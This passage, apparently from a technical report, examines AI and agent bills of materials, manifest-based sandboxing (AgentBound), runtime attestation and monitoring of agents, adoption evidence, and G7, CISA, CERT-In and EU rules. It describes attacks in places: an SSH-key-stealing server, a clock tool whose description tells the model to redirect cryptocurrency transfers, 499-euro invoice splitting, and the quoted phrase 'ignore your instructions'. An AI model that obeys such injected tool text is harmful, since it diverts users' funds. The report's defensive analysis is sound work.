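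The rule first confirms that the model comes from the right registry and carries the operator's signature. It then requires an AI-BOM signed with the same key and reads the licence in it. Mikhalev tests the rule daily and on every change by trying to start seven programs. The cluster should admit one and refuse six, each for a different stated fault or an untrusted source, and the test checks both the refusals and the reasons for them. This is good practice because a rule that refused everything would otherwise appear to work.

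The published rule, however, requires only one model in the AI-BOM to have one permitted licence, so a file listing an MIT model and a GPL model would pass. The rule also relies on the declared licence, so if the author had entered "MIT" by mistake, the cluster would have admitted the model.

A company could write a similar rule for agents, such as refusing any payment agent whose manifest has no approval limit or one above 500 euros. This would stop an honest developer from deploying an agent with the wrong setting, but a manifest that falsely states a limit of 500 euros or less would still pass.

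*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the agent itself instead of a claim about it. Just before the model runs, the system compares the model, the code of each approved tool and a hash of the system prompt with values recorded at setup, and stops if any differ. So far the system exists only as a simulation. The comparisons run in the same process as the rest of the simulated system and produce no signed report, so they would give little assurance to a customer who distrusted the operator. The check also runs only once, when a request arrives, so it could miss a tool that someone replaced halfway through a task.

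### Comparing traces with the manifest

Once the agent is running, a monitor can check each logged action against the manifest. It would find a mismatch, for example, if the database's log contained a change to a supplier's account number but the manifest listed only read access.

The hard part is matching system calls to the permissions in the manifest. A system call might show that the assistant connected to an IP address, while the manifest lists "email suppliers" as a permitted action. The company has to configure the monitor with the mail server's addresses and give it access to the email tool's logs, which show who received each message.

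*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting to the comparison itself. Its system for agents on shared research computers, AEGIS, derives limits on an agent's behaviour from the authorised job and attests to whether the agent's observed actions stayed within them. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster, because several agents could each do a harmless-looking part of a forbidden task. An equivalent for the purchasing assistant would attest that all its actions on a given day fitted the job of paying that day's invoices, which would come closer to answering the auditor's question than a hash of its code.

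### AI-BOMs that monitoring agents update

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, March 2026) proposes using monitoring agents to keep a bill of materials up to date while software runs. The three agents follow fixed rules and contain no language model. One profiles the software before a job starts, another watches what the job loads, and the third judges whether a known flaw matters in that setting. The first two are called MCP (Model-Container Profiler) and A2A (Agent-for-Agent Telemetry), but they are not the protocols with the same abbreviations.

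The system takes one snapshot when the job's container starts, another after the job has loaded its dependencies and a third just before the job writes its output. It then merges the three into a single file. A library that the job downloads while running would be missing from the first snapshot but should appear in a later one.

Radanliev and colleagues mainly tested this on data-analysis jobs, such as anonymising records, preparing tables and fitting statistical models. They reran jobs from the recorded information and compared the results. The output was identical to the last byte in 96.4% of cases, compared with 72.1% for ReproZip, the best of three older tools on this measure. The recorded software matched in 100% of cases, compared with 94.7% for ReproZip. Monitoring used about 4% of the processor's capacity.

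These results support using several snapshots to record software that changes during a job. They don't show that the method can keep an agent's manifest accurate, because none of the reported jobs had a system prompt, a payment limit or a language model choosing tools. The system shows its findings to a reviewer, but blocking a job because of a flaw is future work.

A May 2026 follow-up by Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, did use simulated agent systems, with 50 to 5,000 components each. It combined the AI-BOM with records from the running software to decide which known flaws an attacker could exploit. This reduced false alarms by up to 42% compared with matching a static list against a database of flaws. Radanliev and colleagues present the results as evidence of feasibility, not of accuracy in real deployments. The test also concerned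 flaws in components, so the results don't show whether such monitoring would detect an undeclared permission.

### How AgentBound turns a manifest into a sandbox

All of these checks compare a declaration with something else. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the declaration to set limits on MCP servers, which often run as ordinary programs on the user's computer and can reach everything the user can.

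Each server comes with a manifest that contains a short description and a list of capabilities. The list can use only 18 fixed terms, such as reading files, running commands, connecting to the network and using the camera. The researchers based these terms on Android's permissions for phone apps and adapted them to desktop computers. A simplified manifest for the purchasing assistant's invoice reader could look like this:

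```json
{
  "description": "Extracts text from supplier invoices",
  "capabilities": [ "mcp.ac.filesystem.read" ]
}
```

When the assistant first starts the server, the user has to narrow the general capability to a specific permission, such as reading the folder `invoices`. The system then starts the server in a container that can access only that folder. If the assistant requests a permission outside the manifest, such as network access, the system stops. The server's code needs no changes.

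For a server with network access, the user approves specific host names. The system looks up their IP addresses and configures the container's firewall to block all others. Many unrelated websites can share one IP address, so a hostile site at the same address as an approved one would still be reachable. The system also installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so a malicious installation script could contact any host.

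### How well AgentBound generates manifests

Most MCP servers have no such manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator. A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, reads the server's code and documentation and writes five drafts of a manifest. A larger one, GPT-5, merges the drafts and can check them against the code. The researchers ran the generator on 296 popular servers.

To measure its accuracy, two of the researchers each wrote manifests for 24 other servers from this set, without overlap, taking about 20 minutes per server. With 17 possible capabilities for each of the 48 servers, there were 816 entries to compare, and the generated manifests matched the human-written ones on 787 (96.4%). Only 28 of the 48 generated manifests (58%) were identical to the human-written ones.

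The first figure is flattering because most entries are capabilities that a server doesn't have. Both the person and the generator leave out Bluetooth, the microphone and the camera for nearly every server, and each omission counts as a match. Across all 296 servers, the generated manifests listed network access for 83.1%, reading environment variables for 79.6%, reading files for 74.1% and writing files for 49.3%, with the other capabilities much rarer. That is about three capabilities per server. If the 48 servers were similar, only about 150 of the 816 entries were capabilities that a server needed:

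match rate of an empty manifest = (816 − 150) ÷ 816 ≈ 82%

A generator that declared nothing would therefore have scored about 82%. Of the 29 real errors, 23 were capabilities that the generator left out. On the same rough assumption, it missed about 15% of what the servers needed. Bühler and colleagues report a much better recall of 0.96, with a precision of 0.94, but these figures are hard to reconcile with their counts, because when omissions outnumber false additions by 23 to 6, recall over all the entries must be lower than precision.

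The researchers also sent generated manifests to the developers of 96 servers. About three-quarters didn't reply. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 17 acceptances out of 21 decisions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 92%. One developer objected that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses. The sandbox does ask the user for specific variables, but the manifest the developer saw didn't show this.

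The generator's tendency to omit capabilities is a serious fault when nobody enforces the manifest, but only a nuisance when a sandbox does. With enforcement, the server fails when it needs a missing capability, and someone will probably notice and correct the file. Without it, the server works normally and the auditor never learns of the capability. Declaring a capability the server doesn't need causes no failure, so enforcement won't reveal that error.

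### What the sandbox blocked

Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that steals SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. Without a sandbox, the server read a key and sent it over the network. With network access blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access also blocked, it couldn't read the key.

They then tested the sandbox on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. It stopped the attacks in eight and failed to stop those in five. The last server combined several attacks, some of which the sandbox could stop. Two of the eight servers it stopped had secretly switched from their normal address to another one. In one failure, a clock tool's description contained an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with a different tool. Both tools stayed within their permissions, so the sandbox had nothing to block.

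The paper concludes that the sandbox prevented every attack that targeted system resources and exceeded the declared limits. This is nearly true by the definition of a sandbox, so the ratio of eight to five is more informative, though 14 servers are too few to estimate a rate for real attacks. The researchers also wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing. A company that relied on generated manifests, or on users who approve requests without reading them, might get less protection.

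The sandbox slows servers only slightly. Starting a server took 89 to 433 milliseconds longer, depending on the server and the machine. After that, common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.3 on a Linux machine. A single reply from a language model usually takes far longer than either delay.

For the purchasing assistant, the sandbox would prevent a compromised invoice reader from sending invoices to a stranger. It wouldn't prevent a false invoice from changing a supplier's bank details through the accounts query, because the change would use the same database connection that the tool needs to work. Restricting the database login would prevent that change.

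### Declarations that enforcement can make true

When a system sets the agent's limits from its manifest, those limits make some of the declarations true. If the manifest lists one folder and the container receives only that folder, the invoice reader can't read any other unless the sandbox has a flaw. For these capabilities, the manifest sets an upper limit on what the server can do, though it may list more than the server needs.

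*AgenticOS* proposes requiring developers to write high-risk agents in a restricted language that contains only the operations in the manifest. For agents written in ordinary languages, it would reject any call it doesn't recognise. Both rules would limit what developers can build, much as AIBoMGen's closed platform does.

| Declaration | What could enforce it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice reader sees one folder | A container with only that folder | Flaws in the container software |
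| The accounts query only reads | A login created from the manifest, without write rights | Whether it reads more than it needs |
| Payments above 500 euros wait for approval | A payment service that takes its limit from the manifest | Invoices split into smaller payments |
| Email goes only to suppliers | A mail gateway with a list of addresses | What the emails contain |
| Approvers check each large payment | A required click from a named person | Whether that person looked |
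| The assistant exists to pay genuine invoices | Nothing | Whether each action serves that purpose |

A company could also apply the idea beyond sandboxes, for example to the approval limit. If the payment service reads its limit from the manifest, a manager who wants to raise it to 2,000 euros has to change the manifest, so the declared and enforced limits stay the same. The company then has to control who may edit the file, because an edit changes what the assistant can do.

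Purpose is different because the same permitted action can serve a good purpose or a bad one. An assistant that pays a known supplier 499 euros may be settling a genuine invoice or a fraudulent one, and the folder, login, limit and address list are the same in both cases. AgentBound's manifest includes a description of the server's purpose, but the sandbox doesn't use it. Similarly, software can require someone to click before a large payment and record who clicked and how long they took, but it can't make that person compare the account number with the one on last month's invoice.

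## Evidence of adoption

It is hard to find out how many companies have written manifests for their agents. When people say that the software industry has "adopted" bills of materials, they may mean that a standard exists, that tools support it, that producers publish files, that the files are complete, or that someone uses them to make decisions. Each of these can happen without the next. For example, CycloneDX could add a field for approval limits and a company's software could support it, but the company might never produce a file for its purchasing assistant. Even if it did, auditors might never open the file.

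| Kind of adoption | Ordinary SBOM | AI-BOM | Agent BOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard exists | Yes | Fields exist, but no agreed minimum | Drafts and a prototype |
| Tools support it | Hundreds, though few for reading files | Some generators and commercial services | A few early scanners |
| Producers publish files | Some, and the number is growing | Scattered reports | No sound count |
| The files are complete | Varies with the generator | Good on identity, poor on limitations and risks | Known only for researchers' own examples |
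| Someone uses them to decide | Less than their advocates want | Mostly demonstrations | Little or no public evidence |

### Standards without an agreed minimum

SPDX and CycloneDX both have fields for models and datasets, so in a narrow sense a standard for AI-BOMs exists. But Friedman and Leiserson (2026) find no broad agreement on which of those fields every AI-BOM should contain, and they describe practical implementation as "nascent". They wrote their memo, *Driving AI Transparency*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Allan Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, first at the Commerce Department and then at CISA.

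The G7's guidance lists 48 fields as minimum elements, but it is voluntary, so a supplier can leave out any of them. Friedman and Leiserson also object that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Friedman told CyberScoop that he feared a "fire, ready, aim" situation, in which everyone produces AI-BOMs but each company does it slightly differently.

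The memo offers 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models, as a starting point for discussion. None of them covers approvals, credentials or memory. Even if governments and suppliers agreed on this list, it would not include the 500-euro rule. Friedman and Leiserson leave out controls because people would first have to agree on which ones to list and how to describe them. They also consider current methods for overseeing agents at runtime too immature to require of everyone.

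### Tools that write files and tools that read them

OWASP CycloneDX counts more than 300 tools that support its format, covering over 20 programming languages, but this self-reported figure doesn't show how many companies use them. Support is also moving into programs developers already use. In OpenSSF's *Accurate Swift SBOMs* (2026), two Apple engineers discuss building SBOM generation into the tools for Swift, Apple's programming language, so developers wouldn't need a separate scanner.

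Fewer tools can read the files. In a June interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Friedman asked why only one asset management tool, software a company uses to track what it owns, could take in SBOM data. The host, Josh Bressers, who works for Anchore, a company that sells SBOM software, recalled that users of Syft, an open-source scanner, wanted support for SPDX 3 when no library for it existed in Syft's programming language. He said the small Syft project had to write much of the library itself. Ordinary tools may be similarly slow to support CycloneDX 2.0 after its release.

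Friedman and Leiserson know of at least two open-source projects and several commercial services that generate AI-BOMs. Scanners that can produce a partial inventory for agents are even newer.

Protocols that could supply a manifest's entries are much more widely supported. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and found that 20 support MCP and 6 support A2A. These numbers don't measure the use of agent BOMs, because an agent can use MCP without anyone producing a manifest for it.

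### How many producers publish files

Ordinary SBOMs are the nearest precedent, and even their independent counts are small. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) cites an earlier study that found 186 open-source repositories with SBOMs. The researchers in that study looked for projects that depend on known SBOM generators, so they would have missed projects that produce their files another way.

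*Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites interviews and a survey of practitioners that found limited adoption of software bills of materials (SBOMs). It also cites a GitHub study, possibly part of the same research, that found growing adoption. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) refers to rapid growth in recent years. These descriptions are compatible if SBOM use has grown quickly from a low level.

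Some studies of SBOMs cover far more projects. *Beyond Compliance* describes one that compared four SBOM generators on 7,876 repositories. Researchers can run a generator on any public project, even if its developers have never published an SBOM, so such a large sample is not evidence that developers publish SBOMs.

Public counts also miss files that suppliers share only with customers. In an older interview with the podcast Tech Transforms, Friedman pointed out that an SBOM doesn't have to be public. But customers don't always get one either. Bressers gave a second-hand example from one aircraft manufacturer, where someone told him that suppliers were refusing to provide SBOMs. He put this down to the contracts not requiring them.

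Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AI-BOMs internally, possibly because it expects the government to ask for them. They don't name the contractors or say how many systems the AI-BOMs cover.

There seems to be no reliable count of agent BOMs in use. The 13 files from Dutta and Moharir's experiments aren't evidence of adoption, because the researchers wrote them to test their own format. A useful count would also need to be compared with the total number of agents companies run, and outsiders can't see most of those agents.

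### AI-BOMs for 97,940 models

In the largest study of AI-BOMs so far, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models (about 3.3%) with more than 100 downloads. For each model, they ran a generator from OWASP's GenAI Security Project that reads the information on the model's page, such as its model card, licence and settings, and writes a CycloneDX file.

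The researchers therefore produced all 97,940 files themselves, and the models' publishers may never have made an AI-BOM. The study measures how much documentation a program can extract from these pages, not how many publishers use AI-BOMs.

The generator also gives each file a score out of 100, based on five categories of fields.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present |
|---|---|---|
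| Required fields, such as the format and version | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts, such as name and licence | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% |
| External references, such as links to code and papers | 10 | 68.0% |

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × maximum points

final score = sum of the category scores × penalty factor

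A file loses 10% of its points if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It loses 5% if five or more important fields are missing, and the two penalties can add up.

The average score was 54.3, and scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7. An average of 54 sounds like half marks, but a model with almost no documentation scores nearly 47. The generator writes the required fields itself, and every model on Hugging Face has a name and a web page. A file with the lowest observed result in every category, and only the 5% penalty, would score:

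(20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95 ≈ 46.6

This matches the lowest score in the study. An average publisher's documentation appears to add only about eight points to the score the generator gives almost any model, though Erfan and colleagues don't make this calculation.

The rates for individual fields are more informative than the score.

| Field | Share of the 97,940 files |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
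| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% (19 files) |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, metrics, autonomy type | 0% |

Almost every file also has a description, but only 211 of the descriptions (0.22%) contain more than placeholder text. A check for the field alone would pass nearly all the files.

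Intended use has been a standard heading since the original proposal for model cards, so it is hard to believe that none of 97,940 popular models has a statement about it. More likely, the generator doesn't find such statements or doesn't put them in the intended-use field. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 files against the generator's own score reports, but this wouldn't reveal text that the generator had overlooked on a model's page. The low percentages therefore reflect what the generator could extract, and some publishers have probably documented more.

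Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to this problem because the same tool processed all of them. Among models with both a linked paper and declared datasets, 49.0% of files listed technical limitations, compared with only 7.2% among models with neither. An auditor who finds a model with no paper and no declared datasets will probably have to ask its publisher about limitations as well.

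The study has limited relevance to an agent like the purchasing assistant. An outside supplier hosts the assistant's model, and a closed model like that may have no page on Hugging Face.

### What agent developers disclose

The AI Agent Index comes closer to covering what an auditor would ask. For the 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, Staufer and colleagues searched public documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. They then gave the developers four weeks to send corrections, and four developers responded with substantive comments.

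Of the 1,350 entries, 227 (17%) had no public information. Among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) had none. That share was highest for agents that automate business tasks, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. Companies buying something like the purchasing assistant are therefore choosing from the category with the least public information.

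Developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by third parties. Nine agents had documentation of a sandbox. Only four had a system card for the agent itself and not just for the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage in the paper mentions only two, but the main findings list four.)

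An empty entry in the Index means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information. The developer may still have a safeguard, or may describe it to customers under contract. The filled entries don't show that a safeguard works, because the researchers relied on documentation and did not test the agents' behaviour. The Index is also almost a year old, and some of these products have changed since.

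Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had the most consistent and extensive safety reporting, though it varied between their products.

| Company | Example from the Index | What the Index found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Information for all eight safety entries, the only agent of the 30 to have this |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | A system card, a terminal with limited network access, and user approval for sensitive steps such as checkout |
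| Google | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | A system card for the agent |
| Microsoft | Copilot Studio | A company-wide responsible AI standard, but no system card for the agent |

Most of this information is prose, but programs can use some of what the companies release. OpenAI publishes a key that websites can use to verify that a request came from ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI and Google have also released the code of the programs that run Codex and Gemini CLI, so a scanner could look for tools in it. The key doesn't show what the agent may do, and although the code shows what a program does, it doesn't declare what the program should do. The Index's findings include no machine-readable manifest of tools, permissions and controls from any of the four companies, though one may exist.

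Better disclosure by developers would still leave gaps. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the agents in the Index, lets a business build its own agents from templates. Actions need approval by default, but the business can change this during setup, and agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. HubSpot can document the default, but only the customer can record what it chose. If the purchasing assistant ran on a platform like this, the company that set the 500-euro rule would have to provide the entry for it.

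### Whether anyone uses the files

In the September conversation in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), Friedman described widespread awareness of SBOMs and a fairly healthy set of tools. He added that the companies that once sold tools only for SBOMs had all changed direction, because they realised that the point is to use an SBOM, not just have one. Friedman is a senior technical adviser at the Institute for Security and Technology, technologist in residence at TPO Group and an adviser to Spice Labs, a software supply chain company that sponsored the conversation, so his account is useful but not neutral.

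In June Friedman had been blunter, telling Open Source Security that "we aren't using this data well enough" and blaming the makers of vulnerability management software for not building SBOM data into their products early on. His November interview with Schleifer (2026), *Software Transparency Is Changing*, also covered what organisations should do with the data once they have it. Friedman has spent a decade promoting SBOMs and has a professional interest in their success, so his complaint about how little people use them carries more weight than his praise for the tools.

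Part of the difficulty is getting the files to the people who need them. OWASP CycloneDX acknowledges that handing documents directly to every organisation in a supply chain has never happened on a large scale. It is developing the Transparency Exchange API, through which a customer could find a supplier's files or ask a specific question, such as whether a known flaw affects a product. A security team would probably find that answer more useful than a file with thousands of entries.

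Good evidence of use would be a decision that changed because of a file, such as a buyer rejecting a supplier or a security team repairing one system before another. Mikhalev's cluster meets that description because it blocked a model over the licence in its AI-BOM, but it is a demonstration, not a record of what companies normally do. For agent BOMs, even a published example of an auditor refusing or restricting an agent because of its file would be progress.

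### Why suppliers hold back

Cost is the most ordinary reason. Friedman said in June that giving customers everything is expensive, so suppliers need to know what they have to provide. Without an agreed minimum, each customer can ask for something different. Friedman and Leiserson expect that suppliers will have to map the same facts onto several sets of requirements, and that customers will need special systems and training to handle the files they receive. They warn that suppliers may then spend too little on transparency, or too much on collecting data that does little to manage risk. An agent adds to the expense because someone has to update the file whenever a tool, a login or an approval limit changes.

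Many suppliers of the largest commercial models treat their training data and its history as trade secrets, so some of the most important fields often can't be filled in for the models that most agents use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these fields anyway and have suppliers record the missing facts as "known unknowns", much as CISA recommends for SBOMs.

Suppliers also worry that a bill of materials could help attackers. Friedman replied in the Tech Transforms interview that sophisticated attackers can already analyse the software and that automated attacks don't use SBOMs, while defenders do need the information. His argument is good for a program that anyone can download and take apart, but weaker for an agent that runs on a company's own servers, because an outsider can't easily discover its approval rules. If the company published the purchasing assistant's manifest, a fraudster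 would know to send invoices for 499 euros. The company therefore has good reason to show the approval rule to its auditor but not publish it on its website.

A detailed file can also create legal risk. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between a product and its bill of materials can be a breach of contract on its face. Buyers may like that, but it gives cautious suppliers a reason to declare as little as possible. Anyone who copies tool descriptions into a manifest unchecked runs this risk, because roughly 13% of the tools in the study of MCP servers had descriptions inconsistent with their code.

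### Why they might publish anyway

Suppliers have little reason to produce these files until customers request them, which customers rarely do while no one produces them. Contracts can break this deadlock. Bressers says he once hoped that companies would produce SBOMs because it was the right thing to do, but now believes they won't without regulation. His employer would gain from such rules, but his account of the aircraft manufacturer's suppliers also supports this view. He says he sees more requests for SBOMs in contracts. Friedman wants buyers to write them into procurement documents, and new legal duties could add to the pressure on suppliers.

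SBOMs help a company respond to incidents faster, a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone else demanding them. The Tech Transforms interview includes an estimate that having SBOMs across a company's products would save thousands of hours a year whenever the next Log4j appeared. In 2021, researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, and many companies had to search their systems for the library. The reasoning behind the estimate is sound, although the figure is a prediction rather than a measurement.

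The same would apply to agents. Suppose the company runs 40 of them, and the outside firm's email server turns out to be copying every message to a stranger. If each agent had a current manifest, the security team could search for the server's address, list the agents that use it and revoke their tokens within minutes. Otherwise, the team would have to ask the people responsible for each agent, some of whom may have left.

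The company gets this benefit even if it never shows the files to anyone, and keeping them private avoids most of the problems with secrecy and exposure. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that buyers could begin by requiring suppliers to keep such records internally and answer questions about them, although buyers would then have to trust that the records exist and are good enough. If companies take this route, counts of public files will miss most agent BOMs.

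## Uses in regulation and procurement

Governments can require manifests even when customers don't ask for them. So far they have required them for ordinary software but not for agents. Several cybersecurity agencies recommend AI-BOMs, EU law will soon require SBOMs for many products, and other rules require information that a manifest could include. None of the rules below requires a file that states the purchasing assistant's 500-euro limit.

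### The G7's minimum elements, cluster by cluster

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, working with the European Commission, published a list of what a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain. The list expands on the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which only outlined the contents. France's agency, ANSSI, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

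The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's published lists contain 50 elements in seven clusters, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48.

| Cluster | Elements | What it could record about the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the file, when and with which program, and a signature |
| System level | 9 | The assistant's name and version, the accounts database, data sent to the bank |
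| Models | 13 | The outside supplier's model, with its version, licence and limitations |
| Datasets | 10 | The data that developers used to train and test the model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The PDF library, the tools, a link to a list of hardware |
| Security | 4 | Encryption, access controls, defences against prompt injection |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

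Tools appear under infrastructure software, where the examples are firmware, package managers, libraries, frameworks, runtime environments and "tools used by the AI system". An author could therefore list the payment tool, which can send the company's money to a stranger, alongside firmware, but the guidance doesn't mention the tool's credential, permissions or side effects. The group may have meant ordinary software tools rather than the functions an agent calls.

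The system data flow element covers outside services, web search and protocols between agents. If the assistant could ask another firm's records agent to update supplier details, this element would show an auditor that the two agents exchange messages, but not that the records agent can change a bank account number.

The group gives defences against prompt injection as an example of a security control, and specifically mentions agents in that example. Its other examples include role-based access, input and output filters, and physical controls. Human approval isn't among them, though an author could perhaps list it as an "administrative measure". Friedman's objection that such fields are too open-ended, which he also raised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, applies here. One supplier might block invoices that contain the words "ignore your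 instructions" while another tests its defences against thousands of attacks every week, and both could truthfully declare that they have prompt injection controls.

Memory has no element of its own. The company could list its table of supplier notes as a database under system components and link to a document on how the assistant uses data, but neither element requires it to state the 180-day retention period or which people and agents can write to the table. The system prompt has no element either.

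The group considered adding an element for an AI system's level of autonomy, or decision-making. It recognised that this could help judge how much damage a compromised system might do, and that agents make the question more pressing. It left the element out because jurisdictions may handle autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

That reason is understandable in a document that so many agencies had to agree on, but weak for a voluntary list. Recording a fact doesn't commit any country to regulating it, and "pays up to 500 euros without approval" means the same in every country. A single autonomy level might not have added much, though, as SPDX's yes-or-no field shows. A list of the actions an agent can take without a person would be more useful, and countries could attach their own labels to it.

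The guidance creates no legal duties. Following it could still help a company comply with some obligations under the EU AI Act, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The agencies write that an SBOM for AI is not enough on its own and has to feed into other security tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

### The 2026 minimum elements for all software

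Two months later, CISA and its partners updated the 2021 minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs. There are now 17 data fields, nine for the SBOM itself and eight for each component. Ten are new, including hashes, licences and the author's signature. The update applies to AI software but adds no elements for it, and refers readers to the G7's list. An agent's SBOM could therefore have all 17 fields filled in correctly without any information about what the agent is permitted to do.

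An SBOM must list every software component but may exclude files that aren't code, a rule that suits ordinary programs better than agents. In a word processor, the excluded files might be icons and templates, but in an agent they include the system prompt and the written instructions in its skills, where *SkillScope* found most of the excessive actions. CISA allows SBOM authors to include security-relevant files such as configuration files, so a buyer can ask for the prompt's hash, but a supplier that leaves it out still meets the minimum.

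CISA and its partners removed SWID tags from their list of SBOM formats because few tools support them. This gives OWASP less reason to write the SWID version of AgBOM it had planned.

For a buyer of agents, the rules on how suppliers should handle SBOMs may be more useful than the data fields. These rules, which CISA wants contracts to address explicitly, cover how often the supplier issues a new file, how it corrects mistakes, who gets access and how it marks missing information. A buyer may consider errors when judging a supplier's risk, and may treat a file as incomplete if the supplier withholds essential data. All of this could go into a contract for the purchasing assistant with only a different trigger for new files, such as any change to a tool, a login or the approval limit.

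### India's guidelines on AI-BOMs

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency response team, published a list of minimum elements ten months before the G7 did. Its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025) list 19 elements for an AI-BOM. Most describe the model, including its version, developer, licence, training data, performance and environmental impact. None covers an agent's tools, memory or permissions. The closest is "security requirements", which covers encryption and access control for the model's data and users' information.

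An element for out-of-scope usage could help an auditor. If the developer of the assistant's model had written that nobody should use the model for unsupervised payments, the auditor would have good reason to question the assistant's permission to pay 499 euros alone.

CERT-In's guidelines are firmer than the G7's about who should ask for the files. Suppliers of AI to India's government, public sector and essential services "must" provide an AI-BOM with the listed elements, in an established format such as SPDX or CycloneDX. However, AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. The requirement therefore binds suppliers mainly when a public buyer writes it into a contract.

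CERT-In also recommends that buyers keep an internal AI-BOM based on the supplier's and regularly audit the process for accuracy and completeness. This division of work is sensible for agents because the supplier knows the libraries and the model, but only the buyer knows which database login it gave the agent.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of "products with digital elements" (hardware and software) to identify and document the components in their products, including by drawing up an SBOM in a commonly used, machine-readable format. This requirement applies from 11 December 2027. The Act's requirement to report vulnerabilities and incidents to the authorities has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on the market.

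The Act applies only to products supplied on the EU market in the course of business, so its effect on an agent depends on how the company obtains the agent.

| How the company gets its purchasing assistant | Does the Act require an SBOM? |
|---|---|
| Its own staff build it for internal use | No, because nobody supplies it on the market |
| It buys a program and installs it | Yes, from the manufacturer |
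| It buys a program that can't work without the manufacturer's own online service | Yes, and the product includes that service |
| It uses the assistant purely as a cloud service | Usually not, though another EU law covers the security of larger cloud providers |
| It downloads a free open-source agent that earns its developers nothing | No |

Even where the Act applies, it may not cover the parts of an agent that are hardest to inspect. It excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The purchasing assistant's manufacturer would have to secure its own online service, but probably not the outside supplier's model or another firm's email server.

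The required depth is also modest. The SBOM must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", meaning the components the product uses directly. The assistant's PDF reader would be listed, but the manufacturer could legally leave out the 12 smaller libraries that the reader relies on. If someone found a serious flaw in one of those libraries, a search of the SBOM would not show that the assistant contained it. CISA's voluntary guidance expects the SBOM to list every indirect dependency too. A manufacturer that sells in both markets would do better to produce the more detailed file.

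The EU Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a software bill of materials (SBOM) does not cover permissions or approval rules (Springlex, 2024), but some of the Act's other provisions concern them indirectly. Products must prevent unauthorised access, keep their attack surface small, and record relevant activity, such as access to data or changes to it, unless the user opts out. If a company used the opt-out to switch off an AI assistant's log, the manufacturer's documents would still accurately describe a product that keeps one. Only a manifest for the company's own installation could show that the log was off.

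Customers have no right to see the SBOM. It belongs in the technical documentation, as Springlex shows, and the manufacturer decides whether to share it with users. Market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can obtain it with a reasoned request, according to the glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*. The company's auditor has no such power and would have to negotiate for the file.

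Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, member states may not add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a product that the Act covers, but any public or private buyer may set stricter ones for its own purchases. A city council could therefore refuse to buy a payment agent that comes without an agent bill of materials. The Commission may also specify the format and elements of the software bill of materials (SBOM) in later rules, though a list of permissions might fall outside the Act's definition of an SBOM.

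### What the EU AI Act requires

As Friedman and Leiserson point out, the EU AI Act requires technical documentation on subjects such as architecture, software components, training data and testing. It does not require a bill of materials of any kind. A manifest could provide part of the required information, but a supplier could also comply with a long document written for people.

The fullest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public services. Paying supplier invoices isn't on the list, so the purchasing assistant is almost certainly not high-risk, regardless of how much money it can move. If the same company used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would normally be high-risk.

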